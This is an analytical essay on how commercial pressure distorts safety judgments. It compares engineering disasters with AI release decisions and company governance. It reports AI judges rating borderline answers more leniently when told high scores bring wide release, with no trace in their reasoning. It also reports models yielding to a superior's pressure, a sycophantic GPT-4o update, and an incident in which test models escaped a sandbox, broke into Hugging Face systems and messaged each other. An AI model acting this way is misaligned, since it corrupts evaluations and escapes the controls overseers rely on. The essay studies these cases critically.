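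On two sets of safety questions, the notes reduced the share of "unsafe" verdicts by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the note. In the worst case, a version of DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1 per cent of borderline harmful answers unsafe under the neutral prompt, but only 23.3 per cent when told that high scores would lead to wide release. A careful judge should, if anything, become stricter when millions of people will use the model. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so a company that looked there for bias would have missed it.

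The share of "unsafe" verdicts fell in only 46 of the 72 comparisons. It rose in 16 and did not change in 10, even though Gupta and colleagues counted the unchanged results as lenient. Some of the falls were improvements, because the judges had been wrongly calling safe answers unsafe. The experiment also did not include a harmless note of similar length for comparison, so perhaps any extra text would have had some effect.

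*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) included that kind of control and tested nine newer models, among them versions of GPT-6 and Claude. Each model estimated how much a fictional manufacturer should set aside for costs such as warranty claims. The documents supported only half of management's explanation for its low figure, so the correct estimate was halfway between that figure and the audit team's expectation. Someone then disputed the model's estimate without offering new evidence.

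When the client's finance chief asked for a lower estimate, the models gave way in only 2 of 371 trials. Wang also had the finance chief hint that the human auditor might get a job with the client. Most models then referred the matter to a senior colleague (611 of 742 trials), but they did so in only 40 of 742 trials when the finance chief instead mentioned moving offices. In earlier research, human auditors mostly moved towards the client's position when they had a financial reason to.

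Some models gave in more often to pressure from the auditor's own boss. When the partner in charge of the audit asked for a lower estimate, Google's Gemma 4 31B complied in all 38 trials and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48. The six GPT-6 and Claude models lowered their estimates in only 10 of the 538 trials in which the partner or a colleague asked them to. When the partner hinted at a promotion, the GPT-6 models referred the matter upwards in 72 per cent of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

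An AI developer that uses an AI judge is more like an auditor's boss than an auditor's client, because the developer writes the judge's instructions. Auditing standards also state that a client's opinion is not evidence, and the models may have learned that rule. AI safety has few rules this explicit, so models that resist a client's opinion in an audit may not resist a developer's in a safety test.

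An AI judge might also favour models from its own maker. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, reports a test on four models that shared a maker with one of the judges. Researchers replaced that judge with one from DeepSeek. On 250 samples for each model, the share of "safe" verdicts changed by at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official inquiry, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of risk, and managers gave the lowest. At a risk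 of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles.

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
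| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers put the risk more than 30 times lower than NASA's engineers did, and the independent engineer gave the highest figure, so the common account of honest engineers and deluded managers is too simple. Roughly, the more a group had at stake in the engines, the lower its estimate. Four estimates are too few to prove that these stakes caused the differences, and Rocketdyne, as the manufacturer, may simply have known more about its engines.

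The pressure acted partly by loosening the standard of evidence over several years. The engineers had designed the O-rings not to erode at all. When hot gas eroded a third of one ring's radius, officials described this as a safety factor of three, because a ring in a test had failed only when cut three times as deep. NASA also loosened its rules for turbine blades. It originally treated a crack as a failure and required sample parts to run without failing for twice the time it was certifying. It later certified blades for as long as the shortest run that had produced a crack, and then proposed to count only a broken blade as a failure, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

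The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident similarly found that managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first failed to recognise the problem with the booster joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

On the night before the launch, the pressure shifted the burden of proof. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was 26°F (−3°C). One NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and the most senior of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then approved the launch.

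Lund's testimony to the Presidential Commission explains how he changed his mind without reassuring test results. He said that NASA had always made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly, but that evening the company found itself trying to prove that the motor would not work, and could not. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against the launch, had no data to quantify his fears. If the launch had required proof of safety, that lack of data would have been a reason to wait.

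The warning did not reach the NASA officials who made the final decision, so they did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The role of money is harder to establish. NASA had a schedule to keep but was not selling anything. Thiokol was selling boosters to NASA, and Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* mentions the view that Thiokol's managers were thinking about a bid for a new contract. But the senior manager who spoke of hats told investigators that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The testimony is good evidence that NASA, a powerful customer, pressed Thiokol, but weaker evidence that Thiokol gave in to protect its income.

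Price, who compares Challenger with AI, points out that Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the part they were worried about. They could explain how the cold would stop it from sealing. People who test AI models can rarely describe a failure in such detail before it happens, so a company that asks them to prove that a model is dangerous will often be able to launch it.

### Nimrod

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which the defence company BAE Systems drew up with a Ministry of Defence team, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

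Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, found a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The pressure therefore affected what the assessors looked for from the start. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, their task was to show from old design documents that the aircraft was safe, rather than to look for gaps in its safety. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

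In the speech *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Judiciary UK), Haddon-Cave listed cuts in the ministry's funding among the distractions of those years. A ministry short of money has a reason to hope that a safety case will not require expensive repairs. But he also blamed incompetence and complacency, and people can be complacent about an old aircraft even when they gain nothing from it.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases encourage biased judgements even when nobody is careless. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommended asking analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe.

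Defenders of safety cases can reply that a good reviewer provides that opposition, which is why Buhl and colleagues consider one essential. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser, and its safety case still missed the main dangers. Leveson's remedy would also help less if a company stopped looking after a few failed attempts to show danger.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, who represented the regulator while Boeing paid their salaries.

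In 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. The pressure seems to have affected what information reached the regulator. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of such employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

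Boeing had an unusually specific financial motive to present MCAS as a minor change that pilots did not need to learn about. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the new model. This promise does not show why any particular employee kept quiet, but it is better evidence of a commercial motive than the inquiries into Challenger and the Nimrod found.

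### Pressure on AI releases

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable test and trial results. It decided to release the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

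In this case, the pressure affected how much weight each kind of evidence received. Users' approval is commercially valuable, but it is also a natural sign that a product is good, so people could rely on it in good faith. But people tend to like flattery, so the fault itself may have partly produced the figures that supported release. OpenAI's account does not establish that revenue influenced the decision, and a charity with the same figures might have made the same mistake.

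Shorter testing can reduce the evidence a company collects about a model's safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its most powerful models, compared with several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

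Some disputes are about whether a company's own rule applies to a new model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases collected by The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. In 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the rule did not cover models designed for coding. It later released another model with a score of 49 per cent. That model may have been more honest, or xAI may have trained it until it just passed, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

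In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's rules therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. No outside body could settle the disagreement before release. Even if OpenAI read its rule correctly, the critics had reason to distrust a reading that let the company release its product.

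Gallagher also reports a rare insider's account of such pressure. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. He is well placed to know about the pressure, but insiders are less able to tell whether it changed anyone's judgement. The advisers in the auditing experiments, for example, badly underestimated their own bias.

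### The decisions that nobody investigates

Accident inquiries start with decisions that went wrong, so they cannot show how often pressure distorts decisions in general. Suppose an industry makes 100 release decisions and five turn out badly. Investigators find that managers had overruled a worried engineer in four of the five. That finding is hard to interpret without knowing how often managers also overruled worried engineers in the other 95.

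| Decisions in which managers overruled an engineer | Failure rate when they did | Failure rate when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| 40 out of 100 | 4 out of 40, or 10% | 1 out of 60, or about 2% |
| 80 out of 100 | 4 out of 80, or 5% | 1 out of 20, or 5% |

Overruling engineers was associated with a much higher risk of failure if managers did it in 40 decisions, but it made no difference to the failure rate if they did it in 80. The investigators would have found the same four cases either way. Nobody has counted the AI releases that went ahead over an objection and turned out well.

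Such a count would still not prove that commercial pressure caused the failures. Managers may overrule engineers most often on new and difficult designs, which would fail more often anyway. Schedules, habit and loyalty can produce the same mistakes without a profit motive. NASA and the Ministry of Defence, for example, are public bodies, and Moore and colleagues found bias in advisers who earned the same fee whatever they said.

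Case reports are better at showing where a decision could go wrong than how often this happens. After reading about Challenger, a company can check whether its testers have to prove that a system is dangerous. The check takes little effort, so the company can do it without knowing how common the problem is.

### Releases that companies held back

In 2026 AI developers delayed or restricted several valuable models. In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software, because the model was so good at hacking. In August, Axios reported, OpenAI slowed its launch of Astra over cyber risks that it could not rule out. In November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, on top of its pause in general releases. He said that no incident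 had prompted the delay.

These decisions are evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that a company with enough money at stake will always find its product safe. They are particularly informative because the companies acted before any disaster forced them to. OpenAI also treated its uncertainty about Astra as a reason for caution, applying the burden of proof that Thiokol's managers abandoned.

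How much the companies gave up is harder to determine. Anthropic opened a model of the same class as Mythos Preview to general customers in June, with extra safeguards, so the restriction delayed wider sales by about two months. By November, the models Wang tested included a version of GPT-6 Astra. A company can also keep using a model it does not sell, as Anthropic does with Model 2. Caution also has commercial benefits, since it may reassure large customers and regulators and can spare a company blame for a serious cyberattack. A short delay could therefore follow either from an assessment that money did not influence or from a careful calculation of the company's interests.

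Later in November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model in-house did not make it safe. The Axios report does not establish what share of employees held these views, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to reporters. But AI company employees, who often own shares in their employer, have a financial reason to think well of its products. If many of them still doubt that the strongest models are safe to release, commercial pressure has not removed the doubts of the people closest to the work, as at Thiokol, though it could still affect whether those doubts reach the people who decide.

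## Who decides inside the company, and which reasons they may weigh

On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's head of engineering had to judge the seals and help decide whether to launch in the same conversation. A company can avoid this by giving the two jobs to different people. It can also forbid decision-makers from acting on certain reasons, such as profit. OpenAI has such a rule for its directors, while Anthropic relies mainly on who has to approve a decision.

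### Separating assessment from decision

The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, gave the classic account of this division in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Critics had suspected agencies of adjusting their estimates of a chemical's danger to suit the regulations they wanted. The council's committee distinguished risk assessment, which estimates the harm, from risk management, which chooses what to do about it. Assessors ask what harm a chemical causes, at what doses, and how much of it people are exposed to. Managers then weigh these findings against costs, technical options and politics. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two distinct so that readers could tell the science from the policy. Jeffrey's advice that scientists should report a probability and let others act on it leads to the same division.

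But the committee did not want to put the assessors in a separate institution. Assessors there would still have to make some choices that evidence cannot settle, such as how to predict the effect of a small dose on people from the effect of a large dose on rats. The committee preferred that agencies write guidelines for these choices in advance. It also worried that isolated assessors would produce work that regulators could not use.

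That worry was the main theme of a successor report, *Science and Decisions* (2009). By then some assessments had taken more than ten years, and others gave officials little help in choosing between policies. The new committee wanted managers and assessors to discuss the available options at the start, so that the assessment could compare them. It still insisted that managers not influence the results.

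An AI company can easily make the mistake that the 2009 committee described. Suppose a safety team spends six weeks estimating the chance that a model will help someone attack a power grid if it is released to everyone without a filter. The executives, however, are choosing between releasing it to everyone with a new filter and releasing it to 200 vetted firms. The team's estimate may be excellent, but it covers neither option. Even though nobody with a commercial interest influenced the estimate, the executives will have to guess at the risks of both options.

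Closer contact has its own risk, because an executive who explains the options will often reveal which one she prefers. In the experiments by Moore and his coauthors, working for one side was enough to shift people's valuations. The executives could instead list the options in writing before testing starts, without ranking them, and stay out of the drafting. The assessors should be free to add options the executives left out, such as waiting.

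### Reasons to ignore a reason

Separation protects the estimate of risk, but the decision-maker must still weigh that risk against something. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the philosopher Joseph Raz described "exclusionary reasons", which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons, even good ones.

In one of Raz's examples, a friend offers Ann an investment late in the evening, and she must answer by midnight. She is too tired to trust her judgement, so she turns the offer down without trying to work out whether it is a good one. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own view of the investment's merits, but it is not evidence about those merits. In another example, Colin has promised his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only for the son's sake. An expensive school would prevent Colin from leaving his job to write a book. That is a real reason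 against the school, but because of his promise he disregards it, unless it would also affect his son.

A director who overvalues profit is in a similar position to Ann. Suppose she must decide which of four models to release. The table gives each model's effect on everyone outside the company, after subtracting the expected harm, and the profit at its proper worth. Profit is relevant because it goes to people who can use it, so she ought to release a model whenever the two figures total more than zero. Without realising it, she counts profit at three times its worth.

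| Model | Effect on everyone else | Profit | True total | Total as she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| B | −1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| C | −6 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| D | −8 | 4 | −4 | 4 |

An unbiased director would release A and B, for a total gain of 8. The biased director releases all four models, for a gain of 1. If she ignored profit altogether, she would release only A, for a gain of 6. She would lose the gain of 2 from B but avoid the combined loss of 7 from C and D.

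Ignoring profit is better here only because her bias is large. If she counted profit at less than twice its worth, she would get all four decisions right, and a rule against considering profit would only make her lose model B. She could also correct for the bias if she knew how big it was, but people tend to underestimate their own bias, as Moore's advisers did.

The rule also doesn't prevent errors in the table's second column. A director who wants to launch model C may persuade herself that its effect on everyone else is 1 instead of −6. She could then release it without considering profit. A company that excludes profit from the decision therefore still needs assessors whose estimates the director cannot change.

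Outsiders will find such a rule as hard to check as Douglas's limits on the role of values, because Raz's exclusionary reasons govern what a person acts on, not what she knows. A director who has read a sales forecast can still vote on safety, provided she doesn't base her vote on it.

### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as returns for its stockholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

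The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object to its recapitalization. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both officials made their consent conditional on a list of commitments.

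OpenAI made a commitment like Colin's promise in the memorandum it signed with the California Department of Justice (2025). On safety and security issues, the company's directors must "consider only the Mission", so they have to leave stockholders' financial returns, and everything else, out of account. The company's certificate of incorporation contains this rule, so it is more than a statement of good intentions.

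The rule applies to the company's board when it deals with safety and security, and to everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role. This committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety practices in both the development and the deployment of models, so its members can object to how the company trains or tests a model as well as to its release. They can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds, and OpenAI agreed to give the committee an effective right of approval by contract.

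The rule does not explicitly extend to other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, regretted this in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The memorandum also names only directors and committee members, not the executives and engineers who make most safety decisions. And OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue. Cutting testing from six weeks to two, for example, could be classed as a safety issue or a scheduling matter, and that classification determines whether the directors may consider revenue.

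The wording of the mission also matters, because directors may consider only the mission. During the restructuring, OpenAI dropped a reference to safety from a statement of its mission. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, writing in Fortune (2026), took this as a sign that OpenAI now ranked profits above the safety of its products. But the memorandum left the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation unchanged, so the shorter statement probably does not change what directors may weigh.

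### Who sits on the committee

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and only observes meetings of the company's board. When the restructuring took effect, every other Foundation director sat on both boards. As company directors, they may weigh stockholders' returns when they discuss prices or hiring, but they have to set those returns aside when they discuss safety, even in the same meeting. The memorandum requires annual training to help them do this.

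The Foundation also has money at stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it received 26 per cent of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this right might bias the committee towards speed. The Foundation is a stockholder, so a plain reading of the rule bars its directors from considering its returns in a safety decision. But it would spend those returns on charity, so the directors could easily mistake them for part of the mission.

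The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had formally requested model delays twice, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback. He gave no details that would show how much the delays had cost. The lack of pushback may mean that the committee has real authority, or that it asked for little the company minded giving.

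### The dispute over compliance

In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed each of OpenAI's commitments and rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. Its main evidence was an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

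These look like bad decisions about safety, but they do not show why anyone made them. Staff may have kept the tests running to protect a launch date or because they failed to see the danger. One team noticed in May that the models were exchanging messages but did not understand what this meant. The rule does not name employees, who seem to have made the decisions. Not For Private Gain did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. The incident is therefore weak evidence that directors weighed profit when they should not have.

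It better supports another of the coalition's complaints, that the committee may be unable to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". A rule about directors' reasons would not affect any safety decisions the company makes without consulting a director.

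OpenAI appears not to have answered the critique point by point. It had already said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. He has only an observer's seat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to have a second director serving only on the Foundation's board within a year, and the appointment filled that vacancy, which the coalition had pointed out. The Foundation presented the appointment as building on its 2025 commitments and said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

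*OpenAI Report Card*, a review campaigners published that October, called this the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards. That is a fair description of the boards, but the committee is smaller and can halt a release, so one more independent member may matter more there than on a board of 11.

### Anthropic's approval chain

Anthropic has no equivalent rule against considering profit. It is also a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this form allows directors to pursue stockholders' financial interests together with the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Anthropic's protection is that certain people must see and approve a decision.

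Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts assess the risks and draft each Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks some outsiders for comments. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and decide what to train or release.

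The same two people therefore judge whether the assessment is good enough and choose what to do about it. This blurs the distinction the 1983 committee wanted to keep clear. An executive who dislikes a finding can send it back as inadequate instead of openly overruling it. Anthropic makes this harder to hide by showing the final, unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and can choose to send them to someone who does not work under the officer.

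The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it. They must approve it too only if an argument from marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. The policy does not define "a major role", and the officer's duties include making judgement calls about what the policy means. In a doubtful case, the officer, who is one of the two executives, would therefore help decide whether their decision needs approval from the board and the Trust.

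Of everyone in this chain, the Trust has the least reason to favour a launch. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whose arrangements are meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Their special Class T shares let them elect and remove some of the directors, currently enough for a majority of the board. This gives them considerable power over who runs Anthropic, but replacing directors is a clumsy way to stop a particular release. The directors they choose are still allowed to weigh stockholders' interests. The trustees also cannot veto changes to the policy, because the board approves those and only has to consult them.

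OpenAI's committee can already stop a model's release on safety grounds if its members learn of the problem. Anthropic's trustees have less money at stake than the OpenAI Foundation does, but they have no comparable power over an ordinary release.

### What the stock listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 but did not revise its policy, so the approval chain stayed the same. The listing also did not automatically weaken the Trust. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company offered Class A common stock, while the trustees' power to elect directors comes from their Class T shares.

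The Trust's position still depends partly on stockholders. When Anthropic set up the Trust, it allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Early investors had put money into a company that advertised its unusual structure, but public investors may know little about that structure and can sell the next day. Before the listing, Anthropic was preparing to give Amodei and other founders shares with extra votes. Such shares could protect the company from impatient investors, but would also give more influence to executives who already make the release decisions.

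The listing probably changes incentives more than formal powers. Executives and employees who own shares can now see within minutes how the market reacts to a delay. Amodei nevertheless announced the delay to the next model's training less than two weeks after trading began. One decision so soon after the listing cannot show how the company will behave after several bad quarters.

### When the mission needs the money

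Colin could still consider his job if losing it would affect his son. A director who may consider only the mission has a similar but much larger exception. Before the restructuring, OpenAI said that the change would help it "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission". In describing the new structure, OpenAI says that the mission and commercial success "advance together". If that is true, a delay that reduces income also sets back the mission, so a director can count the loss without mentioning stockholders.

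Anthropic hardly needs the exception, because its policy already lets it cite its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research as benefits in a Risk Report. It can also argue more easily than OpenAI that commercial value serves its purpose. According to the Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026), the company exists to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. A company that has to develop advanced AI to fulfil its purpose must earn or raise enough money to keep doing so. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which it could in principle do without building AGI itself.

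The argument is sometimes sound. Suppose a safety fix would delay a launch by two months and cost the company $2 billion in sales, $100 million of which it would have spent on safety research. A director who considers only the mission may reasonably count the lost $100 million, though she should count less if the company could protect the research budget by cutting something else. But she may instead reason that a company that falls behind can do nothing for humanity, so the whole $2 billion is essential to the mission. In the earlier example, this reasoning would put the profit from models C and D back into the calculation as a benefit to the mission, along with her bias about how much it is worth.

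A stricter rule would exclude the company's income from safety decisions, even when that income would support the mission. This would occasionally go badly wrong, for instance if a long delay would bankrupt a careful developer and leave the field to careless ones. The rule could allow an exception for threats to the company's survival, which few two-month delays would pose. Directors who used the exception would have to record the evidence for the threat and the mission work that would be lost.

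OpenAI has accepted in principle that its mission and its commercial success can conflict. In its Charter, which contains the principles it agreed to use in carrying out the mission, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does, and to help that project instead. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it may not be legally binding. Still, a director who argues that OpenAI must stay ahead for the sake of the mission would have to explain why the same mission could require it to help a competitor build AGI first.

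## Outside reviewers, their payment and their powers

A director who ignores profit must still rely on evidence the company's own staff produced. Outsiders can check that evidence, but if the company chooses them, pays them and decides what they see, they may be little more independent than the staff. In the experiments by Moore and his coauthors, auditors were more lenient when they thought the company had hired them. A trial in western India tested whether a different arrangement could make auditors more truthful.

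### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution on three visits and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

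*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They left about half the plants under the old system and made four changes for the rest.

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not look for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
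- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system made such false readings 80 per cent less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the old system was more to blame than the auditors' characters.

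The plants responded too, cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them and could have their electricity cut off.

Duflo and colleagues made the changes as a package, so they cannot tell which one produced the results. They think the changes depended on each other. If nobody had checked their readings, auditors could have kept a higher fee without doing better work. Checks alone would have done little while a reputation for leniency still won auditors new clients, and random assignment alone would still have left them with a fee below the cost of the measurements. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that paying for accuracy had a benefit of its own. An AI company that copied only the fixed fee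 could not cite the experiment as evidence that its arrangement works.

The experiment also relied on engineers being able to return to a chimney and measure the sulphur dioxide again. A second team can rerun a test on an AI model, but nobody can measure the true chance of a catastrophe, so reviewers' pay can't depend on how close their estimates came to it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could plant a known fault in a copy of a model and count how many reviewers found it, though reviewers who are good at finding planted faults might still miss natural ones.

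The Gujarat results may also make sincere bias look easier to correct than it is. Many of the false readings there look invented or careless, and money and checks can discourage both. Moore's advisers, by contrast, were trying to be accurate and were biased even on a flat fee. Random assignment might help with that kind of bias, because an auditor has less reason to identify with a plant that did not choose her, but the experiment did not test this separately.

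### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

Reviews of AI companies are much newer and mostly voluntary. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's February 2026 claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of even an entry-level researcher at the company.

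The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer on offer was a chance of less than 50 per cent, so even if all 16 had put the chance at 45 per cent, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

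Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It did not follow up the low answers in the same way. Checking only the high answers corrects mistakes that make a model look dangerous but leaves those that make it look harmless, like the person in Kelly's example who investigates only unwelcome evidence. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

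One of the five participants never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic had therefore counted a missing answer as a negative one, and METR objected to this in its original review. METR dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

METR had further doubts about the survey. Staff read at the start that their answers would help the company rule the threshold in or out, and the heading for the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own earlier research had found that programmers are poor judges of how AI affects their work. Even a perfect survey would not have been enough, because AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing the researchers. For example, it might run every experiment while people only chose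 the direction.

METR judged the published evidence inadequate and said that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and there were no credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

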